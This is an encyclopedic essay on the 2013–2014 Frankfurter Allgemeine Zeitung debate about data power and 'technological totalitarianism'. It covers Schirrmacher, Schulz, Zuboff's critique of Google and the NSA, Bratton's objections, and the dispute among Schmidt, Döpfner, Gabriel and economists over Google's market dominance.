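# Frank Schirrmacher and the FAZ debate on "technological totalitarianism", 2013–2014

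## How Schirrmacher and the FAZ opened the debate

The debate on "technological totalitarianism" was an exchange of articles in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), a leading German daily, over who holds power when states and companies collect data on everyone. The paper took up the subject in June 2013, after Edward Snowden's revelations about American and British surveillance. The debate itself began in February 2014, when Martin Schulz, then president of the European Parliament, published the appeal that gave it its name. Schulz used the term for the danger that pervasive data collection could end individual freedom without a traditional dictatorship. Politicians, executives, scholars and writers joined in. Frank Schirrmacher, who ran the paper's culture pages, had set out his own view in a book a year before Schulz's appeal.

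Schirrmacher, born in Wiesbaden in 1959, joined the FAZ in his mid-twenties and rose fast. According to Albrecht von Lucke's essay *Von Habermas zu Schirrmacher* (2014), published in the political monthly Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik, he became an editor in the culture section in 1985, succeeded the critic Marcel Reich-Ranicki as its head in 1989, and became a publisher of the paper in 1994. Five publishers, who were not its owners, ran the FAZ together, each responsible for his own parts of the paper. Schirrmacher's included science and the feuilleton.

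A feuilleton is the culture and ideas section of a German newspaper. It mainly carries reviews of theatre, music and books, but it also prints long essays on history and politics, and German intellectuals have conducted some of their best-known disputes there. Von Lucke considers the historians' dispute of 1986 over the Nazi past the last big one to start among academics. Schirrmacher wanted the newspaper itself to start such debates. He brought genetics, nanotechnology and the internet into the FAZ's feuilleton, which had focused on the arts, and eleven editors left in two waves after disputes with him over its direction. Early in 2010 he asked a blogger to write for the FAZ, and the blogger wrote about the loss of control over personal data.

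Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large store of secret documents in 2013. Some of the first reports, in early June, covered PRISM, an NSA programme for obtaining users' data from internet companies. Reports on Tempora, a British programme for tapping transatlantic fibre-optic cables, followed about two weeks later. PRISM was especially relevant to the FAZ debate because the NSA was drawing on data that companies had gathered for their own business. Critics of the spying therefore had to decide whether they also objected to the companies' business.

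### Schirrmacher's diagnosis

Schirrmacher had formed his view before the first Snowden reports. His book *Ego: Das Spiel des Lebens* ("Ego: The Game of Life") came out four months earlier, in February 2013. It starts from game theory, the mathematics of choosing well against opponents who are also choosing, which American strategists used in the Cold War to think about nuclear conflict. As von Lucke summarises the plot, strategists who had lost their purpose after 1989 took the theory to Wall Street, along with its model of the human being, *homo economicus*, who always calculates his own advantage. Schirrmacher argued that the model had been a convenient simplification for economists, but that once algorithms had spread everywhere, it described what people had actually become. Von Lucke did not find the thesis very original, since critics on the left had long attacked the triumph of *homo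 economicus*, though tracing it through the nuclear strategists was new.

Schirrmacher's most important claim for the debate was that intelligence agencies and commercial firms, which he together called "Big Data", use people's data to build a digital double of each person. In *Digital disobedience* (Görtz, 2013), a Deutsche Welle interview from 2 July 2013, he went further and said that the digital self "has in many instances already replaced the real self". He added that the real self cannot correct the copy because it does not understand how the copy was made.

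That last step goes further than an ordinary complaint about privacy. People who find a wrong address in a file can ask for a correction, but they may never learn that a company or an agency has classed them as a risk, and would not know which of a thousand harmless details had led to it. So Schirrmacher put transparency first, and wanted citizens to be told once a year what others had gathered, stored and read about them. Even that would only partly address his complaint, since a list of stored data does not explain how anyone interprets it.

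When the book appeared, reviewers had called him paranoid and a conspiracy theorist. He told Görtz that describing paranoia is different from being paranoid. He held that the systems were paranoid, because they work by trying to find out what a person is planning or hiding. Ranga Yogeshwar, a physicist and television presenter who took part in the same interview, called the charge facile. The book had come out before the news of PRISM, and he thought that news made it look like an understatement.

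This reply seems fair on data collection. PRISM confirmed that agencies had access to data held by private companies, which was the part of *Ego* easiest to dismiss as fantasy. It did not confirm that nuclear strategists had remade human nature, or show how often a profile replaces the person it describes. Schirrmacher spoke to Görtz of "many instances" but gave no number or example.

Schirrmacher had been working on the theme of displaced judgement for some years. One of his earlier examples was the ash from an Icelandic volcano that grounded aircraft across Europe in 2010. The publisher Jakob Augstein (2017) retells Schirrmacher's article about it in *Reclaim Autonomy*, a collection Augstein edited in his memory. A computer simulation run in Britain had indicated a danger to engines. No measurements backed it, yet once the simulation was in, the rules left pilots, airlines and authorities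 no discretion. They became spectators who had to act like algorithms. The observation about discretion is a good one, but Augstein concedes that nobody wants to answer for a crash, and a cautious human being could equally choose to stop flights until someone has measured the ash.

Augstein also quotes Schirrmacher's explanation of why he would not treat agencies and companies as separate problems. Schirrmacher wrote that the military and economic spheres had merged. Private firms could now produce data with military precision, and intelligence bureaucracies could exploit that data by the standards of private business, weighing efficiency and risk. Shoshana Zuboff, the American scholar who joined the debate in 2014, later built on much the same idea.

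When the Guardian came under attack for publishing Snowden's material, Schirrmacher wrote a comment in its defence, which survives on John Naughton's blog as *NSA/GCHQ surveillance and human rights*. He predicted that people would one day see the affair as the moment when democracies began to realise "that the political cost of new technologies still needed to be negotiated". His concern extended beyond the secret services. Every citizen with a smartphone now had countless points of contact with the network, and he wanted to know who controlled and analysed them, and why. He cited the idea of Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, that the digital self takes the place of the true one, and argued that, if so, these were questions of human rights. This position is more modest than the one in *Ego* and easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on a theory of how the Cold War ended, only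 on the premise that voters had never agreed to the terms of the new technologies.

Von Lucke accused Schirrmacher of a "jargon of the apocalypse" and pointed to an earlier example. In *Das Methusalem-Komplott* (2004), Schirrmacher had predicted a war of the generations, with the real shock reaching Germany between 2010 and 2020. Ten years later, von Lucke found the book's tone close to mad, and recalled that the FAZ had amplified it for months. He also noted that Schirrmacher's politics had shifted, from hope in the free play of market forces in 2002 to writing by 2011 that the left might have been right. But von Lucke did not dismiss the alarm about data. In the summer of 2014, it had just emerged that Facebook had shifted the moods of nearly 700,000 users by altering their news feeds, and he thought this made Schirrmacher's fear for the autonomous self very topical.

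### The articles of 2013

On 8 June 2013, within days of the first PRISM reports, the FAZ published *Ein totalitäres System* ("A Totalitarian System") by Yvonne Hofstetter, managing director of a German company that develops artificial intelligence for industry. Hofstetter (2013) argued that software trained to find the best solution to everything was making people first calculable and then steerable. Her clearest example came from plans for French cities, where a program on each lorry's tablet would bid for parcels in an auction and the driver would simply follow the route it had won. She called the system totalitarian because it reaches into every social relation and drives everyone to maximise their own advantage.

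The FAZ had therefore printed the word eight months before Schulz used it, and Hofstetter connected it to an economic logic. She mentioned PRISM in only one sentence of her article, but she gave the kind of example that Schirrmacher left out. In experiments, employees had applied for vacancies at their own companies, and the screening software had rejected their digital doubles as unsuitable, even though the employers already knew the people themselves.

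Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, the federal justice minister and a member of the liberal Free Democratic Party (FDP), published *Frontalangriff auf die Freiheit* ("Frontal Attack on Freedom") on 9 July. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger (2013) argued that a government does not satisfy the rule of law merely by having a statute to cite, and that laws made and carried out beyond public and parliamentary control have no place in a constitutional democracy. She considered PRISM and Tempora the low point so far of a development that began on 11 September 2001. She had asked London and Washington for an explanation. London had replied that everything was lawful and the rest was secret, and Washington had not yet replied.

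Her article presents companies mostly as unhelpful sources of information. At a crisis meeting in Berlin, which Facebook did not attend, Google and Microsoft could not rule out that intelligence services were spying on them. She directed her main criticism at German politicians. Sigmar Gabriel, leader of the Social Democrats, had written in the FAZ on 2 July about the digital enemies of the open society. She retorted that governments led by his party in the German states had just voted to bring back data retention, the blanket storage of everyone's telephone and internet connection records. That autumn's election visibly influenced her article, but she identified a real inconsistency that critics who look only at Silicon Valley can easily miss.

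Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, connected the two sides later that summer in "Information Consumerism: The Price of Hypocrisy". Matthias Kirschner of the Free Software Foundation Europe recommended the essay to fellow members on 20 August and summarized its main points in *My name is America and I'm a dataholic* (Kirschner, 2013). Morozov argued that governments cannot build insecure networks and expect only Western agencies to benefit from them. He also argued that the same Google algorithms keep email free for the user and open to the NSA, which in future may not need to spy because it could buy the data on the market. He saw this as the result of market logic replacing morality. If he was right, the legal controls the minister wanted would not affect the supply of data.

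Schirrmacher himself wrote *Ego* and the comment on the Guardian, and he gave the interview. Hofstetter's article ran in the politics section and came from the FAZ's Sunday edition. The minister's article was a guest contribution about her own department's work. Neither article shows any sign that he commissioned it, although Hofstetter's worry about selfishness built into machines is very close to that of *Ego*. Morozov was closer to him, and Augstein counts him among the thinkers Schirrmacher had gathered around his project.

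### The exchange of 2014

The pieces that gave the debate its shape appeared within little more than three months.

- 6 February: Martin Schulz publishes his appeal against technological totalitarianism.
- 28 February: the poet and essayist Hans Magnus Enzensberger offers rules for people who want to resist.
- Early April: the entrepreneur Robert Maier publishes "Angst vor Google" ("Fear of Google").
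- 9 April: Eric Schmidt answers Maier for Google in "Die Chancen des Wachstums" ("A Chance for Growth").
- 16 April: Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of the publishing house Axel Springer, answers Schmidt in an open letter. The online version carries the date of 17 April.
- 30 April: Shoshana Zuboff publishes "Dark Google".
- 16 May: Sigmar Gabriel, by now economics minister, sets out the political consequences he would draw.
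- 12 June: Schirrmacher dies of a heart attack, aged 54.

Schirrmacher acted as an editor in these months. Journalists at the Süddeutsche Zeitung, the FAZ's main rival, wrote after his death that nobody was as persistent in having a theme examined from every side, by people with a stake in it and people without one. Some of the exchange needed no prompting, though. Schmidt was replying to an attack on his company, and Döpfner explained in *Why we fear Google* that he was writing because Schmidt had repeatedly mentioned Axel Springer. Once the first two or three pieces were out, the debate could continue partly through such replies.

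### The book and the memorial

The Berlin publisher Suhrkamp published *Technologischer Totalitarismus: Eine Debatte* in May 2015, as a paperback of about 280 pages. Schirrmacher is credited as editor, though he had died eleven months earlier. Neither the bookseller's description nor the book trade's publicity identifies whoever finished the work. *The Ghost in the Machine*, a Frankfurter Buchmesse catalogue of books on artificial intelligence, lists contributors including Schulz, Enzensberger, Schmidt, Gabriel and Morozov. It also lists the novelist Juli Zeh, the former interior minister Gerhart Baum, the blogger Sascha Lobo, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck and the Canadian scholar and politician Michael Ignatieff.

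Zuboff and Döpfner are missing from that list, which is odd, given how central they were to the argument. However, the list ends with "and many more", and the fair described the volume as a collection of all the articles written in the debate. By that description it should include "Dark Google" and Döpfner's letter, but publicity of this kind is weak evidence either way. The volume probably omits the articles of 2013. The publisher's description of Schirrmacher (2015), *Technologischer Totalitarismus*, starts the discussion with Schulz's appeal of February 2014, and the publicity names neither Hofstetter nor Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger. Morozov is listed, but that is weak evidence that the 2013 articles were included, since he wrote for the FAZ regularly. A reader who knows the debate only from the book may therefore think it was mainly about Google, with the NSA in the background, when in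 the summer of 2013 it was at least as much about the state.

In the autumn of 2016 the Rudolf Augstein Foundation held a one-day symposium in Schirrmacher's memory, attended by Schulz, Morozov, Baum and the computer scientist Constanze Kurz. Suhrkamp published the resulting book, *Reclaim Autonomy*, in 2017, with sections on democracy, the power of digital corporations and technology's effect on thinking. It includes essays by Hofstetter and Zuboff. In his preface, Augstein wrote that Schirrmacher was not a man of the left, but that his defence of human autonomy had become a left-wing project. In his view, politicians had capitulated and had not dared to take on the banks, the data companies or the intelligence services.

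Andrian Kreye, who had co-written that tribute in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, reviewed the book for the same paper. In *Schirrmacher's Heritage*, the English version of the review, Kreye (2018) thought the choice of authors worthy of Schirrmacher and called the project honourable, above all because so little of his spirit was left in the FAZ's own feuilleton. But he thought it futile to claim Schirrmacher's inheritance. Schirrmacher's gift had been to start the right debates ahead of their time, when one could still read a utopia or a dystopia into digital technology, and he had done both. By 2018, Kreye wrote, digital conferences were fully occupied with "a brutal present". He referred readers who wanted to know where the next debates would come from to Edge, John Brockman's internet forum, where Schirrmacher had often found his own.

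## Schulz and Zuboff on data power as a threat to democracy

On 6 February 2014, Schulz, a German Social Democrat, published an appeal titled "Warum wir jetzt kämpfen müssen" ("Why We Must Fight Now"). The FDP leader, Lindner, and Zuboff both replied in the FAZ. Lindner (2014), in *LINDNER-Gastbeitrag für die „Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung“*, thought the phrase "technological totalitarianism" summed up the risks well, and acknowledged an invitation to liberals to think about them together with Social Democrats. Zuboff (2014), in *The New Military-Informational Complex and What You Should Wear*, a blog post of 13 February, called Schulz's appeal a moving essay and reported that he wanted a new social movement to humanise and civilise the technological revolution.

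In May, while campaigning to become president of the European Commission, Schulz told Reuters that anyone who knows everything about citizens, firms and politicians has a degree of power that does not belong in a pluralistic democracy (NDTV, *EU president hopeful urges Google's dominance be subject to regulation*). This argument applies even to a company that has never abused its power, because it could still put pressure on politicians and voters would have no way to remove it.

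Schulz gave a fuller statement on 28 January 2016 at a data protection conference in Brussels, in his *Keynote Speech at CPDP2016 on Technological, Totalitarianism, Politics and Democracy* (Schulz, 2016). He compared digitisation with the industrial revolution, which had transformed economic and social life. New political movements had formed in response, drawn attention to the social questions of the time and so given European societies a democratic basis. In the long run, technical and social progress had gone together. But Schulz doubted that this would simply happen again, because some of the new technology was meant to demolish the existing order and replace it. He thought people might gain knowledge and prosperity or become "remote-controlled 'data cows'" under a handful of multinational companies, and he expected a mixture of the two.

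The comparison explains why he had wanted a movement as well as a law. It shows less clearly who would join. Factory workers shared a workplace and could stop production by striking, whereas the users of a search engine are scattered, pay nothing and mostly like the product. Schulz named no substitute for the strike. His proposals in Brussels were mainly for legislators and regulators to carry out: a charter of fundamental rights for the digital age, strict data protection, competition law against monopolies, and payment for authors and publishers whose work the platforms reuse. He also wanted to protect people who would rather stay offline.

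### The word "totalitarianism"

The political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski gave the standard definition of totalitarianism in *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956). They described a totalitarian regime as having an official ideology, a single mass party, a secret police that rules by terror, and central control of communications, weapons and the economy.

Most of this was absent from Germany in 2014. There was no single party, and nobody arrested Google's critics, whom its chairman answered in the same newspaper. Silicon Valley had strong beliefs about technology, but no one had to profess them. The closest match was control over communications, because a few companies carried a large share of people's searches and messages, and intelligence agencies could get at much of it, though recording what people do is different from controlling it.

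Zuboff thought it mattered little that people used these services by choice, because taking part in society had come to require the internet. She cited a 2010 BBC poll in which 79 per cent of respondents across 26 countries considered internet access a fundamental right.

Those who kept the word "totalitarianism" were thinking of how far digitisation reached into people's lives. Hofstetter had used it in 2013 because she saw the logic of optimisation entering every social relation, and Augstein later wrote that the totalitarianism of digitisation demanded an equally all-embracing answer. Schulz was more careful in 2016 than his slogan suggests. He told the Brussels audience that the links between agencies and companies, and businesses' appetite for information, could give rise to a new totalitarianism if people simply accepted them. That is a reasonable forecast of what a future government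 might do with the companies' records, but the word is wrong as a description of 2014 because it ignores the terror that defined the historical regimes.

### Zuboff's reply to Schulz

At the FAZ's request, Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, responded to Schulz's appeal a week later. She called the new concentration of power the "military-informational complex", after the "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's 1961 term for the joint influence of the armed forces and the arms industry. In her own summary, she defined it as the convergence of interests and practices between large technology companies and the NSA and its counterparts abroad. Together, she argued, they turned people's data into "weapons of mass detection", with those same people as both the ammunition and the target.

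Schirrmacher had already written that the military and economic spheres were merging. Zuboff concluded from this that technology companies could not credibly defend privacy and that governments were unlikely to restrain the companies that supplied their "information arsenal". She regarded technology as camouflage for choices that businesses and politicians had made, so the response had to be political and social too.

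This creates a difficulty for Schulz, who wanted elected representatives to set the rules, and for Zuboff, who by the end of April was asking the European Union to lead. Britain, then a member, ran Tempora, and Zuboff did not explain why European governments would have less of a conflict of interest than the American government. A possible answer is that the European Parliament and the Commission run no intelligence services. By January 2016 the Parliament and the member states had agreed on new data protection law, which Schulz welcomed, so the governments' interest in company data had not stopped them from regulating its commercial use. The agreement did not settle what the intelligence agencies themselves may do.

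### The argument of "Dark Google"

Zuboff's second essay appeared on 30 April, and on 3 May Gurstein (2014) sent the full English text to a mailing list on internet governance in a message titled *Shoshanna Zuboff*. He read it as a warning against giving companies like Google a direct part in decisions about the internet.

The essay begins its history with a phrase from the sociologist Norbert Elias, who called dying "a blank area on the social map", a situation in which old customs no longer work and new ones do not yet exist. Zuboff thought the early web was such an area. People tired of institutions built for a mass society went there for information and company on their own terms, and they assumed that the adversarial habits of ordinary commerce did not apply. Google at first seemed to share their expectations. Then, under pressure for profit, Google and Facebook turned to advertising,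 which required them to capture data about users without their noticing. Her examples include the scanning of Gmail messages, among them those of students whose schools used Google's software, and Google's decision in 2012 to combine the data it held on each person from all its services.

In the most original part of "Dark Google", Zuboff argues that companies and agencies have expropriated privacy, where people usually say that it has been eroded. She defines privacy as the right to decide what to keep secret and what to share, so secrecy is only one possible result of having it. On this view, the right to decide has passed from many people to a few organisations, and the total amount of privacy has not shrunk. These organisations also claim a right to keep their own methods secret, and Zuboff compares this additional right to forged money.

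Zuboff's clearest example is Street View. Google launched the service in 2007 and photographed people's homes for publication without asking. According to Zuboff, it took what it wanted and waited for people to stop resisting. In 2010 the German federal data protection commissioner announced that Street View had also been collecting data from private Wi-Fi networks. He called on Google to halt the operation in Germany immediately and delete everything it had captured illegally, and authorities in other countries began their own investigations.

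The Wi-Fi data supports Zuboff's argument much better than the photographs do. Householders never had much power to stop strangers looking at the front of their houses, so the photographs mainly changed how many strangers could look, and from where. But people had reason to think that what they sent over their home networks was private. Google collected some of it anyway, and until anyone outside the company knew, Google alone decided whether to disclose the collection.

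The same case also counts against Zuboff's claim that Google is "absolute". She uses the Encyclopaedia Britannica's definition of absolutism as rule that no other agency regularly challenges or checks, but a public official challenged Street View and several countries restricted it. A company that has to answer to regulators and courts is not an absolute ruler, even though, as she could reply, these checks came late and one at a time.

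Zuboff's other evidence for absolutism is a conversation with Eric Schmidt some six years earlier. She had asked him what would keep Google's interests in line with those of its users. He answered that he and the founders held shares with extra votes, which let them ignore short-term pressure from Wall Street. Zuboff paraphrased this as "trust me; I know best" and added that the shares protected them from every other influence as well. That doesn't follow, because voting shares give no protection against the law.

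#### From data to behaviour

Zuboff expected Google to move from a data business, which finds patterns that help to target advertisements, to a "reality business", which makes money by shaping what people and things do. The idea of "reality mining" came from the MIT Media Lab, where Alex Pentland hoped that phones and sensors would make it possible to map the daily behaviour of large populations. Zuboff noted that Google had hired the inventor Ray Kurzweil and bought robotics and machine-learning companies, a maker of high-altitude drones, and Nest, which made smart devices for the home. In her view, these purchases allowed it to act on the physical world as well as observe it. She raised the possibility of a self-driving car taking its passenger to a restaurant, shop or political rally because someone had paid for the route.

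The purchases show that Google wanted to be in these businesses, but not that it planned to sell control over people's movements. Zuboff admitted that she was describing how a secret plan looked to her.

Zuboff drew on the economic historian Karl Polanyi to explain why such a business would matter. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Polanyi argued that industrial capitalism depended on three fictional commodities, things treated as commodities although nobody had produced them for sale. Human activity became labour, nature became land, and purchasing power became money. Zuboff proposed a fourth, in which reality becomes "behaviour", by which she meant both what people and things do and the data about it.

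The analogy meets the strictest part of Polanyi's definition, because people do not walk to work or talk to their friends in order to produce something for sale. But advertisers buy a chance to reach a likely customer, which a company does produce for sale, so only the raw material is a fictitious commodity, not the final product. The harm also differs. Polanyi's labourer could starve when there was no demand for his labour, while someone whose behaviour has become a commodity loses control over it, perhaps without noticing.

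Polanyi also held that as markets expand, society defends itself with laws and institutions that limit what the market may do with labour, land and money. He called this the double movement. Zuboff wanted a new double movement to limit what the market may do with behaviour, and thought the European Union could represent it. She warned against reducing the issue to older questions of monopoly and competition, because it was rights that a few companies had monopolised.

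When Schulz took up Zuboff's argument in 2016, he endorsed the words "expropriation" and "absolutism" and concluded that politicians and courts must enforce people's ownership of their data. This remedy fits poorly with the theory behind it, because owners can sell what they own. If people may sell the record of their behaviour, the law will have finished turning it into a commodity, though on better terms for the seller. A double movement in Polanyi's sense would keep some of that record off the market altogether, much as labour law forbids certain contracts even when the worker is willing to sign.

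### Bratton's objections

Benjamin Bratton, a design theorist who had worked at Yahoo, answered "Dark Google" on Facebook with twelve objections. The blogger Weiß (2014), in *Wenn die FAZ über Google auf Englisch*, recommended them to German readers on 2 May. Bratton agreed that Google's geopolitical power needed fierce debate but thought the essay lowered the quality of that debate. Bratton (2014), in *Untitled [On 'Dark Google']*, is abusive enough that readers can easily overlook how specific some of his points are.

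The most specific objection concerns a quotation from Mike McConnell, a former director of the NSA. Zuboff wrote that Google had formed a partnership with the agency in 2010, ostensibly because Chinese hackers had broken into its systems, and that Snowden's leaks and other evidence had since revealed "interdependence and collaboration". She then quoted McConnell as saying that reports of a possible partnership pointed to the kind of joint effort the future would bring. Bratton objected that McConnell was talking about the Chinese attack, not PRISM.

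McConnell's phrase "our defensive efforts" supports Bratton. Helping a company keep intruders out is different from obtaining its customers' email. Zuboff had mentioned the Chinese attack just before, so the accusation that she inverted McConnell's meaning is too harsh. Still, the quotation is evidence of cooperation on security and cannot support her broader claim.

Bratton also attacked the whole link Zuboff drew between Google and the NSA, with mixed success. She wrote of a "Google-NSA alliance", in which she included the NSA's imitation of Google's software and its use of Google's cookies (the small files by which websites recognise a browser) to pick targets for hacking. Neither requires Google's help. She also included PRISM, for which the NSA covered the companies' costs, but payment does not show that they were willing. Bratton pointed out that Google had resisted court orders and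 had funded tools to help people get around government surveillance. He was also right that Zuboff offered no evidence connecting the Wi-Fi data from Street View with the NSA, although she discussed them side by side. But he was unfair to mock her for presenting cookies as a sinister new invention, since she had only said that the agency used them.

"Alliance" was therefore the wrong word for what Zuboff had shown. The military-informational complex of her February essay fits better, because it can exist without an agreement if companies collect data for profit and agencies find the collection useful.

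Bratton also complained that Zuboff treated Google and all other platforms, above all Facebook, as one entity. Grouping Google with Facebook is defensible, since both depended on advertising and gained from knowing more about their users. Her claim that the same logic spread to other companies is weaker, because nearly all her cases come from Google. The objection applies more strongly to Schulz. In Brussels he named Facebook, Google, Alibaba and Amazon together as companies that must not shape the new world order, although Amazon earned most of its money by selling goods and computing services. A rule against covert profiling for advertisements would affect these four companies very unequally.

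Bratton's last point was that Zuboff demanded new language and then asked for familiar democratic oversight. That is accurate, but it's a weak objection, because familiar oversight can suit a new problem and the double movement was never meant to be new.

### How the argument became "surveillance capitalism"

In *Big other* (2015), Zuboff developed the polemic into a theory. She described surveillance capitalism as an emerging "logic of accumulation", a way of making profits that has its own rules, and worked it out largely from two articles by Google's chief economist, Hal Varian. This partly answered Bratton's complaint that she had relied on Schmidt's newspaper articles to understand Google.

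Zuboff brought the theory back to the FAZ on 3 March 2016 with *Secrets of Surveillance Capitalism* (Zuboff, 2016), published in German as "Wie wir Sklaven von Google wurden" ("How We Became Google's Slaves"). According to the lines introducing the essay, government control was nothing compared with what Google was doing, whereas two years earlier the NSA had been half of her argument.

Zuboff set out her mature theory in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), which includes a more exact account of how Google changed. According to the Dublin Review of Books, the company at first used data about people's behaviour only to improve their searches. When its backers threatened to withdraw, it used the surplus data to match advertisements to each person. *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (Zuboff, 2019) repeats a point from her reply to Schulz, that companies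 benefit when people mistake companies' commercial decisions for the inevitable result of the machines.

The Economist thought the concept a good way to explain the bargain behind free digital services, but found that Zuboff "lays it on too thick". Morozov made a deeper criticism in *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), his review of the book for the American magazine The Baffler. He argued that the theory is circular, because Zuboff explains the companies' behaviour by the imperatives of surveillance capitalism but infers those imperatives only from that behaviour. Ordinary competition might explain the same facts, since firms gather data when it is profitable and try something else when it isn't. This seems to be a real weakness, and it matters for policy because a law that ended covert tracking would not end a company's dominance.

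### Evidence on steering people

The theory also depends on the factual claim that companies can use what they know about people to change their behaviour without them noticing. Researchers have used chatbots to test the related claim that knowing about people makes it easier to change their opinions.

Personal data seems to make a chatbot's arguments only slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) report experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models. Tailoring the arguments to the individual increased their persuasive effect by less than one percentage point on average. Training the models to persuade and instructing them to fill their answers with information had much larger effects.

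These results are evidence against the idea that a secret profile makes it easy to control people's convictions. They do not address much of Zuboff's case, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions, not what people bought, where they went or whether they accepted the defaults a company had set. The self-driving car in her example takes its passenger to the restaurant that paid for the route, whether or not anyone has changed his mind about where to eat. The experiments also did not test what happens when a company selects most of what a person reads over several years.

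## Schmidt, Döpfner and Gabriel on Google's market power

The exchange of April 2014 began with Robert Maier, a businessman who competed with Google. He had founded Visual Meta, a Berlin operator of shopping portals, in 2008 and sold a majority stake to Axel Springer in 2011. On 3 April, according to the Benton Institute's *In Germany, Strong Words Over Google's Power*, he attacked Google in a long article, "Angst vor Google". The full headline described a search engine that had become a world power, and the FAZ presented that power as a danger to society. Maier had a commercial reason to care, since shopping portals get visitors from search engines and Google also shows its own product offers.

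### Schmidt's defence

Eric Schmidt's reply, "A Chance for Growth", appeared on 9 April. His main example, which Rough Type's *A complicated courtship* quotes at length, was Springer. The publisher had fought Google for years over copyright and competition, and Schmidt had travelled to Germany many times to propose a partnership. Late in 2013 the two companies signed a multi-year agreement to sell some of Springer's advertising space automatically through Google's technology. The Guardian and the Telegraph had made similar deals. Other publishers still wanted charges for links to their articles and antitrust action against Google, Facebook and Amazon. Schmidt warned that such measures would create an "innovation desert" in Europe, because some companies would leave and others would never start, "blocked by rules designed to protect incumbents".

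Schmidt had a point about incumbents. A large company can more easily pay lawyers to deal with a complicated rule than a start-up can, and newspaper publishers were the older businesses in this dispute. But the Springer deal is weak evidence that the market was working, because companies also sign contracts with a supplier when they have no alternative. Döpfner soon gave this as Springer's reason for signing.

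Schmidt made the argument about choice most fully that September, after publishers ran advertisements against Google. In *We built Google for users, not websites* (Google, 2014), he denied that the company was "the gateway to the Internet". He wrote that people looking for news mostly go straight to a site they know, and that papers such as Bild, Le Monde and the Financial Times got less than 15 per cent of their online traffic from Google. He added that shoppers could start at Amazon and travellers at Expedia, and that people on phones opened an app. He admitted that weather sites lose visitors when Google shows the weather at the top of its results, but he thought this was acceptable because it was good for users.

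### Döpfner's open letter

In *Why we fear Google*, Döpfner (2014) replied to Schmidt's April article. He praised Google's success and said that Springer had been happy with their advertising partnership. Some readers had asked how Springer could be both a party to an antitrust complaint against Google and a Google customer. Döpfner answered that one could call this schizophrenic or liberal, but that Springer had no alternative. He said no other company offered comparable technology for selling advertisements automatically, and no other search engine could maintain Springer's reach.

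Döpfner wrote that Google had 91.2 per cent of the German search market and about 60 per cent of online advertising. Bild had 9 per cent of printed advertising, yet the German cartel office had long treated it as dominant and for that reason had stopped Springer from buying the television company ProSiebenSat.1. Google's annual profit of 14 billion dollars was about twenty times Springer's. After Google changed an algorithm, a Springer subsidiary that competed with Google lost 70 per cent of its traffic within days. Döpfner wrote that telling a publisher to leave Google's listings was like telling an opponent of nuclear power to stop using electricity.

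The comparison with Bild shows that German authorities had acted against Springer at a much lower market share, though the shares come from different markets. The 70 per cent loss shows how exposed one company was, but not that Google meant to harm a competitor. Döpfner implied such intent by remarking drily that the loss was "certainly a coincidence".

Döpfner's most specific accusation was that Google listed its own services above those of competitors, even when its own were worse, without telling users. European publishers and internet companies had complained to the European Commission about this four years earlier. Joaquín Almunia, the competition commissioner, was now proposing a settlement in which rivals could buy places in a new window at the top of the results. Döpfner compared these payments to protection money, because companies that Google had disadvantaged would have to pay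 Google to be seen.

The letter then moved from competition to politics. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had said in 2013 that many exciting things could not be done because they were illegal, and had wished for "safe places" to try them. Google was also reportedly behind some large floating structures. Döpfner asked whether Google was planning a "superstate" at sea, out of reach of antitrust authorities and data protection law. This is the weakest part of the letter, because Google had said in late 2013 that it might use a barge to show people new technology, and Page's remark, though careless about democratic consent, was not a plan to escape it.

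### Gabriel's proposals

Sigmar Gabriel, the economics minister, wrote in the FAZ on 16 May that he wanted to tame "data capitalism". *Marktdominanz von Google, Amazon und Co* (2014), a set of articles in ifo Schnelldienst, the journal of a Munich economic research institute, quotes his argument that "information capitalism" put the whole market order in question. He wrote that monopolists were evading the law with "neo-feudal" high-handedness and that free services were destroying entire markets for goods people used to pay for. He also saw a danger to the future of democracy.

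Gabriel would first regulate internet platforms under rules modelled on antitrust law. As a last resort, he would seriously consider unbundling Google, forcing it to separate its search engine from its other services, much as European law had separated electricity and gas networks from the companies that sold the energy. Both ideas could fit Ordnungspolitik, the German liberal doctrine that the state should set the rules of the market but not steer its results. His complaint about free services fits it less well, because a free product that people prefer can destroy a paid market without anyone breaking a rule.

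### What the economists and lawyers answered

The ifo journal asked in August whether the internet companies were dictating the rules. The economists Justus Haucap and Christiane Kehder were scornful of the public debate and called part of it intellectual waffle, but their analysis conceded more to the critics than their tone did. They began with the usual reasons why online markets come to be dominated by one company:

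- Changing to another service is costly (switching costs).
- A service becomes more useful to one group when another group joins it, as with buyers and sellers on a marketplace (indirect network effects).
- It is difficult to use several services side by side (multihoming).

Haucap and Kehder thought none of these applied strongly to search, yet Google had over 90 per cent of general searches in Europe. They attributed this partly to better quality, but they also thought that quality depended on size. Google received the most queries, so it learned the most about which results people wanted, and it could combine data from its many services to tailor the results. They concluded that Google had some market power, based on the amount of data it analysed.

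Haucap and Kehder were sceptical about evidence of abuse. In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission had unanimously cleared Google of skewing its results, and bias was hard to detect because the algorithm was secret and results differed between users. Still, Google had an incentive to favour its own services. The American scholars Geoffrey Manne and Joshua Wright had argued that users would quickly leave if it did, but Haucap and Kehder found this unconvincing because users would first have to notice the bias.

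Their objections to the remedies were practical. A separated Google could no longer answer a query about Berlin's weather with a forecast. A regulator that had to approve each change to the algorithm would have had 665 to examine in 2012 alone. Giving competitors access to Google's data would reduce its market power but worsen the privacy problem. They preferred the settlement that Döpfner had likened to protection money, because Google would clearly label its own services and users could then look elsewhere.

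Christian Kersting and Sebastian Dworschak, two competition lawyers, denied that Google was dominant. Their article was based partly on a legal opinion that Kersting had written for Google Germany. They argued that authorities had generally not recognised a market where nobody pays, that Google could not start charging without losing its users, and that any other search engine was one click away. They noted that AltaVista, Lycos and Yahoo had each led the market and lost it, and named Blekko and DuckDuckGo among the new challengers.

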